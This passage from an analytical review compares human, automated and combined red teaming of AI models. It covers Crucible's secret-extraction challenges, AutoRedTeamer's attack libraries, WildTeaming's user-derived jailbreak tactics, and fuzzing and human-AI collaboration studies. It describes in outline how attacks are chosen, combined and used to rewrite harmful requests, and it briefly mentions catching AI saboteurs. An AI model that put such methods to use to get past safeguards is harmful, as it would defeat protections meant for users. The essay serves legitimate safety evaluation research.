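The first session can't serve as a comparison condition. Everyone did the three sessions in the same order, so participants had already practised twice when they reached the persona tool, and they then had three times as long to use it. The paper reports no success rates for comparing the sessions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order and call for a controlled experiment. They base their claim that the tool made red teaming more effective mainly on what participants did and said while using it.

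Participants were often surprised by prompts based on personas they had written themselves, and several treated the suggestions as something to react against. One compared the process to brainstorming ideas for cocktails. Another saw a suggestion to emphasise a persona's technical skill and instead thought of a researcher under pressure who had no technical support, which led to a successful attack. Reacting this way is the opposite of anchoring, or at least a very loose form of it.

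Participants who edited the program's prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One person made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the person who wrote the most personas made only three edits and never succeeded. With 11 people, these correlations are fragile, and they don't show that editing causes success, since someone who is close to a successful attack has a good reason to keep editing. But they fit the idea that a suggestion is more useful as a draft than as a finished probe.

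Personas also affected how willing people were to push towards harmful content. Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves, and those who wrote in the first person were more reluctant. Writing about an invented character gave them some distance, which might also make the work less distressing, but the prompts can be less realistic. One participant thought most of them sounded like outsiders describing a group, much as Ribeiro and Lundberg's testers did when they wrote for the other side in politics.

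### Beginners

The evidence is fairly strong that suggestions help beginners get started and report more failures in a short session. Two experiments with very different targets found this, and the one with students used a balanced order. Neither experiment counted the distinct failures that each group found as a whole, so the effect on what a large group of beginners finds together is unknown.

Beginners are also the people most likely to accept a program's mistakes. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), which studied people using a language model to identify phishing emails and network intrusions, warns that users who lack confidence in their own knowledge tend to accept the model's answer. Most of Park and colleagues' students were in that position. A simple precaution would be to show beginners the suggested probes but hide the program's verdict until they have recorded their own. They would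 still get help with ideas, and the developer could recheck the conversations where the two verdicts differ.

### Experts

The best result for experts is the fivefold gain with AdaTest, but the ten participants were experts in language technology, not professional red teamers, and they tested old models on topics chosen for them. A case study from the same work is closer to a real search for unknown faults. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* describes a team that had spent three months on a model that picks out tasks from emails and meeting notes. The team had already tested the model with CheckList and used GPT-3 to generate extra training data. In one hour with AdaTest, two members found many new faults, including some on topics they hadn't thought of testing and others they believed they had fixed.

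These faults seem to have been worth finding. After about four hours of finding and repairing them, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) rose from 0.66 to 0.77 on data it hadn't seen. The team had used the same language model throughout, so the improvement probably came from the rounds of suggestion and selection, although another look by any method might have found some of the same faults. At least in this case, a program's suggestions led specialists to faults that their own list had missed.

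It is still unclear whether that holds for red teamers working on current chatbots. The professionals who used PersonaTeaming seem to have treated suggestions more critically than the students did, but nobody has compared the two groups on the same task. Experts may also have less to gain, since they already know the common tactics. One of four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed about HAAC worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages", which would make the prompts least useful to people with the most unusual ideas. To find out whether suggestions help experts, researchers would need to have experienced red teamers attack a current model with and without them, in random order, and have someone who doesn't know which attacks used suggestions count the distinct failures.

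## Does the combination find more than automation alone?

Suppose that people find 40 distinct failures in a product and a program finds 100, with 30 in common. Together they found 40 + 100 − 30 = 110. The people added only 10 failures to what the program found, although the developer could fairly report that they found 40.

Whether those 10 were worth having depends on what the same money would have bought in extra automation. Say the program's run cost $5,000 and the people cost $10,000. The developer could have tripled the program's budget instead. Programs usually find the easy failures first and then slow down, so assume that each $5,000 uncovers a fixed share of whatever the program could still find. The result then depends on how many failures are within the program's reach:

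| Failures within the program's reach | Found with $5,000 | Of those, found in the second half of the run | Found with $15,000 | Gain from the extra $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 100 | 18 | 105 | 5 |
| 200 | 100 | 41 | 175 | 75 |

People are a better buy than more automation if the program can only ever find 105 failures, because they add 10 and more automation adds 5, but they are a poor buy if the program can find 200. The developer can't know this limit in advance but can check how quickly the program was still finding new failures when the money ran out. Nasr and colleagues' automated search usually stopped improving long before it had used all its queries, so some programs do stop finding new failures early. Even then, a second program that works differently might be cheaper than people.

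A total of 110 also depends on the testers and the program working separately. The total could be higher if the program built on what the testers found, or lower if its suggestions narrowed what they tried.

Published studies rarely report how many failures human testers and automated programs both find, which is the most important number for this question. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their program found 47 confirmed failures in a small open model from OpenAI, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. This is a good result for the program, since equal numbers of queries usually favour people. But the experts could have added anywhere from no new failures, if all 12 were among the 47, to 12, which would raise the total by about a quarter, to 59. Wei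 and colleagues didn't test a combination, and their program started from examples that people had already collected from vulnerability databases and research papers.

### Crucible

The largest dataset on attacks by people, programs and mixtures of the two comes from Crucible, a free website where anyone can try to break AI systems. It belongs to Dreadnode, the company whose agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days, ending in March 2025. In many challenges, the user tries to extract a secret that the target has been told to protect. In others, the user tries to make the target produce a particular phrase or misuse a tool. Most targets were models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral.

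Users could type into a chat page or send attempts from their own code, and Dreadnode supplied templates for the second. Fewer than 2% of single attempts succeeded. Mulla and colleagues therefore also count success per user and challenge, so that one person's whole effort on one challenge is a single case, however many attempts it took. The paper gives the rates and the sizes of the two groups that used automation, and the remaining numbers follow from its totals:

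| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 6,280 | about 2,992 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | about 123 | 76.9% |
| With a mixture of both | 187 | about 118 | 63.1% |

The paper's headline compares 47.6% for manual work with 69.5% for automation. The 69.5% pools the last two rows: 241 solved out of 347. More than half of the "automated" cases therefore included work by hand, and the headline hides the comparison that matters for combined testing, in which the mixture did 14 percentage points worse than automation alone. (The paper also says that 5.2% of users employed automation. That figure is really the 347 cases as a share of all 6,627.)

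A 14-point gap between groups of this size would be unlikely to occur by chance. But it doesn't show that human work made automation less effective, because nobody assigned users to a method.

Many users may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which could make combining the two look harmful even when it helps. In a hypothetical challenge, 100 users start by hand. Fifty solve it, 30 give up, and 20 write a program, with which 12 of them succeed. Ten other users start with a program, and 8 of them succeed. The success rate is 60% for the users who combined methods and 80% for those who used only automation. But everyone in the combined group had already failed by hand, and their programs raised the number of solvers among the original 100 from 50 to 62.

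The way the researchers divided the data has a similar effect. They treated a gap of more than five minutes between attempts as the start of a new session, and they called a case mixed if it contained both manual and automated sessions. The mixed group therefore consists almost entirely of users who needed at least two sittings, which is itself a sign that they found the challenge difficult.

Mulla and colleagues inferred how users had worked from their behaviour, rather than asking them. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. A classifier then picked out less obvious cases for two language models to judge, and a session was labelled automated if either model classified it that way. One model flagged 580 sessions and the other 881, so the boundary is far from clear. Someone whose script worked on the third attempt probably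 counts as manual. The researchers accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

Automated sessions also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Automation could succeed more often for that reason alone, even if its attempts were no better. The paper describes one automated session that failed 613 times before it succeeded. A person would probably have given up much earlier, and the ability to keep trying is a real advantage of automation. But the paper doesn't give the number of automated attempts in the mixed cases, so they may have done worse than pure automation only because they included fewer attempts.

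The choice of challenges doesn't explain automation's lead over manual work. It could have skewed the comparison in either direction, depending on whether people automated easier or harder challenges. The paper lists the manual success rate for each challenge and the share of users who automated it. Manual users would have succeeded about 48% of the time if they had faced the same mix of challenges as the users who automated, which is practically the same as their actual rate. The paper doesn't separate pure automation from mixtures of manual and automated work for each challenge, so outsiders can't make the same adjustment when comparing those two.

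### What Crucible's users found between them

The number of challenges each group solved gives a different picture from the success rates. Users who worked only by hand solved 28 of the 30, and users who automated at least part of their work solved 29. Together they solved all 30, so the users who worked only by hand added one challenge to those solved with automation.

That one challenge is weak evidence of a special human ability. Only two users tried automation on it, while 81 tried by hand, of whom 7 succeeded. The two challenges that only automation solved also had few manual users. Across the site, there were 18 manual cases for every one with any automation, so solving 28 challenges by hand took far more people than solving 29 with automation. The comparison is also limited to challenges that Dreadnode wrote in advance. A user who found an unexpected way for a target to cause harm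 would get no credit unless it also solved the challenge.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising lines of attack and that programs then explore variations on them. Pure automation did better in their own figures, so they base the recommendation on other observations, mainly that people were quicker when they succeeded. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. But as the researchers say, someone who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it, so automation would look slow even if it were just as fast on the same problems.

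They are also inconsistent about which challenges suit people. The abstract and conclusion associate automation with systematic exploration and people with creative reasoning. Some results in the section on solution times show the reverse. People were 13 minutes faster on systematic exploration, and automation was 12 minutes faster on challenges where the target works with other software. Some of these comparisons rest on one or two automated solutions. Dreadnode sells automated testing, so it has a reason to stress the gap between automation and manual work, but no obvious reason to recommend keeping people involved. Crucible's data don't establish that recommendation, though it may be right.

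### Taking the human material out of a program

Another way to measure what people contribute is to remove the human-made parts of an automated system and see how much worse it does. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests chatbots by choosing and combining attacks from a library. The library starts with four attacks that people designed. A language model then reads recent research papers, proposes further attacks, writes the code for them and keeps those that pass a test.

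Zhou and colleagues ran the system on 240 harmful requests against Llama 3.1 70B with three versions of the library:

| Attacks in the library | Share of requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Those designed by people and those added by the program | 82% |
| Only those added by the program | 78% |
| Only those designed by people | 75% |

Adding the human attacks to the program's own raised the success rate by four points, or about 10 of the 240 requests. A difference that small could be luck. The full library also contains more attacks than either part, so some of the gain might have come from its size, whoever had written the extra ones. (The paper's text gives 86% for the full library, but its tables give 82%.)

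The second row compares attacks that people built with attacks that a program built largely from published research, so it doesn't test automation without people. Zhou and colleagues describe only two of the added attacks as new. The comparison suggests that a program can turn a paper into a usable attack, which used to take a researcher's time. It gives little evidence about what would happen if people stopped publishing new attacks.

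Combining attacks made a larger difference than the four points gained from adding the human attacks. The best combination the program found joined two human attacks and succeeded on 83% of the requests, while the better of the two succeeded on 63% alone. How the program chose attacks mattered even more. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 69% of requests when it could use its record of what had worked before, 43% without the record, and 12% when it picked attacks at random.

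*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) draws on a much larger supply of human ideas, taken from people who had not been asked to test anything. The researchers took about 17,000 prompts from public logs of users' conversations with chatbots. They read about 200 and wrote down 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the rest for tactics, and the researchers' software grouped what GPT-4 found into 5,688 distinct ones. To attack a target, the system gives a language model a harmful request and a few tactics, mostly drawn at random, and has the model use them to rewrite the request.

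The researchers compared this with PAIR, an older method in which an attacker model reads each reply and tries again. Both methods used the same attacker model on the same 159 requests. For the second measure in the table, each method had 30 tries at a request. The figure is the average of its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five different successful attacks.

| Target | At least one success, with users' tactics | At least one success, PAIR | One to five different successes, with users' tactics | One to five different successes, PAIR |
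|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 79% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 89% | 66% | 61% |
| Vicuna 7B | 93% | 94% | 88% | 60% |

Adding users' tactics hardly changed how many harmful requests the program could get a model to comply with. It did make the program much better at finding several different ways to get the same request through, at least on GPT-4 and Vicuna. That variety would be useful to a developer training a model to resist attacks. But five attacks that draw out the same forbidden instructions expose only one example of one issue, so the table doesn't show that users' tactics led to more kinds of unsafe behaviour.

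It's also unclear how much of the variety is due to people. PAIR received no list of tactics, so the gain might come from having a long, varied list, whoever wrote it. Repeating the experiment with a list of the same length written by a language model would test this, but *WildTeaming at Scale* doesn't include that version. The researchers did find fewer distinct tactics in prompts from automated methods than in users' prompts, but they had about 400 prompts from each automated method and nearly 17,000 from users, so sample size could explain most of the difference.

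### People alone, a program alone, and both

An experiment that could answer the question properly would test people alone, automation alone, and the two together. In AI safety, the audit by Treutlein and colleagues comes close. A person who read the program's conversations caught saboteurs that its report had missed, but the audit did not test people alone, and the person ran no new tests. Park and colleagues tested AI helpers on 71 students but never ran the helpers without a student.

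The best example with all three conditions comes from outside AI safety. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) added untrained people to a system that looks for security flaws in ordinary software. The system relies on fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing gets stuck when the program checks for something specific that random changes rarely produce. The system then uses a second automated technique, symbolic execution, to try to calculate an input that would pass the check.

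The researchers paid just over 300 crowdworkers to use the software and try to make it do something it hadn't done before. One program, for example, took pizza orders, and the customer had to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. The workers saw examples of earlier inputs, along with messages that nobody had yet triggered. The fuzzer altered the workers' inputs further, and the system showed the results to other workers. Five computer science students also took part.

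| Who or what did the testing | Software crashed, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0 |
| Crowdworkers and students | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 28 |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 |

The full combination crashed 20 more programs than the best automated version, a 55% improvement. If people and the automated system had worked separately and pooled their results, they would have crashed at most 37. Nearly all of the gain came from the fuzzer using inputs that had caused no crash when people entered them, so counting only the crashes that people caused would miss most of their contribution.

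People helped only with programs whose purpose an ordinary user could understand. The total rose from 31 to 51 on those 75 or so programs, but stayed at 5 on the rest, such as tools for processing raw data. In the pizza software, the automated system had reached 19% of the code because it kept sending orders that made no sense, while people reached 52%.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues spent about $2,000 on crowdworkers across all their experiments, so each additional crash cost no more than about $100 in payments. They didn't test what $2,000 of extra computing would have found. But in two cases, the fuzzer found the flaw within an hour when given inputs from people, and didn't find it in an hour with inputs from symbolic execution. More computing time alone might therefore not have helped much, though they chose these two cases to illustrate their point.

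The fuzzers of 2017 lacked everyday knowledge, such as what a pizza is. Current language models have it, so a program could probably now supply much of what the crowdworkers did. In AI safety testing, the equivalent human contribution would be knowledge that the attacker model lacks, such as how a hospital's staff really use its assistant. A tester could describe a realistic situation in which the AI system behaves safely, and a program could then vary it until the system behaves unsafely. A study that scored testers only on their own successful attacks would not measure this contribution.

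A more recent contest shows how closely programs can now match people in conventional security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour university event with 17 new hacking challenges, worth a total of 7,700 points. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 participants an AI assistant and studied how those participants used it. They also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent cost $96.32 to run and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

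An AI agent working alone did better than most teams, even though many participants could use AI. Tang and colleagues found that the people were often the weak point. As the contest went on, they handed whole tasks to the AI assistant but described them badly, and some beginners repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. The agents wrote their own instructions and avoided these mistakes.

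The result is weaker evidence against combined testing than it first appears. The agent in second place was the best of 12 versions. Most of the human participants were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a contest. One human team still beat every agent. The researchers also found that some challenges were hard for people but manageable for agents, and others were the reverse, which is when pooling helps most. They suggest letting an agent do most of the work while a person occasionally steers it and checks its results. Most of the teams instead kept control until they were short of time, then gave up nearly all of it.

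### Why adding people can make results worse

Experiments in other fields suggest that combinations of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks such as medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews. On average, combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI.

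Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI, in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 results, combinations beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone, and in those the combination was 0.35 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The pattern is more credible because it agrees with the earlier review, which people compiled.

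Who is better at the task makes a large difference. In the 2024 review, combinations gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

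In over 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who are bad at it overrule correct answers, as seems to have happened with the hotel reviews.

If this explanation is right, combining human and automated testers will lose failures only in certain arrangements. Someone who labels a photograph with an AI's help has to give one answer, so a wrong human answer replaces a right one from the AI. In a search for failures, however, a useless human probe wastes money but doesn't erase anything the program has found.

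Combining people with automation can find fewer failures than automation alone if people filter what the program produces. Suppose that a program writes 100 probes, 20 of which would expose a failure, and a tester has time to send 50. If the tester chooses no better than chance, they miss 10 of the 20 failures on average, though the program could have sent the other 50 probes for almost nothing. Reviewers also lose failures when they dismiss real ones as false alarms. A program such as GPT-Red is probably better than most testers at prompt injection with a fixed goal, so for that task a developer would do better to let the program send every probe and ask people for new goals.

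The reviews offer some support for dividing the work like this. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these studies may also differ from the others in other ways. The earlier review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Their average gain over whichever of people or AI did better alone was 0.22, but there were too few results to rule out a loss.

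The 2024 review also found that combinations did better at creating content, where they gained 0.19, than at choosing between fixed options, where they lost 0.27, though the gain could have been due to chance. Writing probes is a kind of creation, and deciding whether a reply is unsafe is a choice, so people may be more useful at the start of a test than at the end. But this holds only where the program judges replies at least as well as people do. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, a specialist judged better than the program, so the combination gained at the judging stage, where the reviews would lead us to expect a loss.
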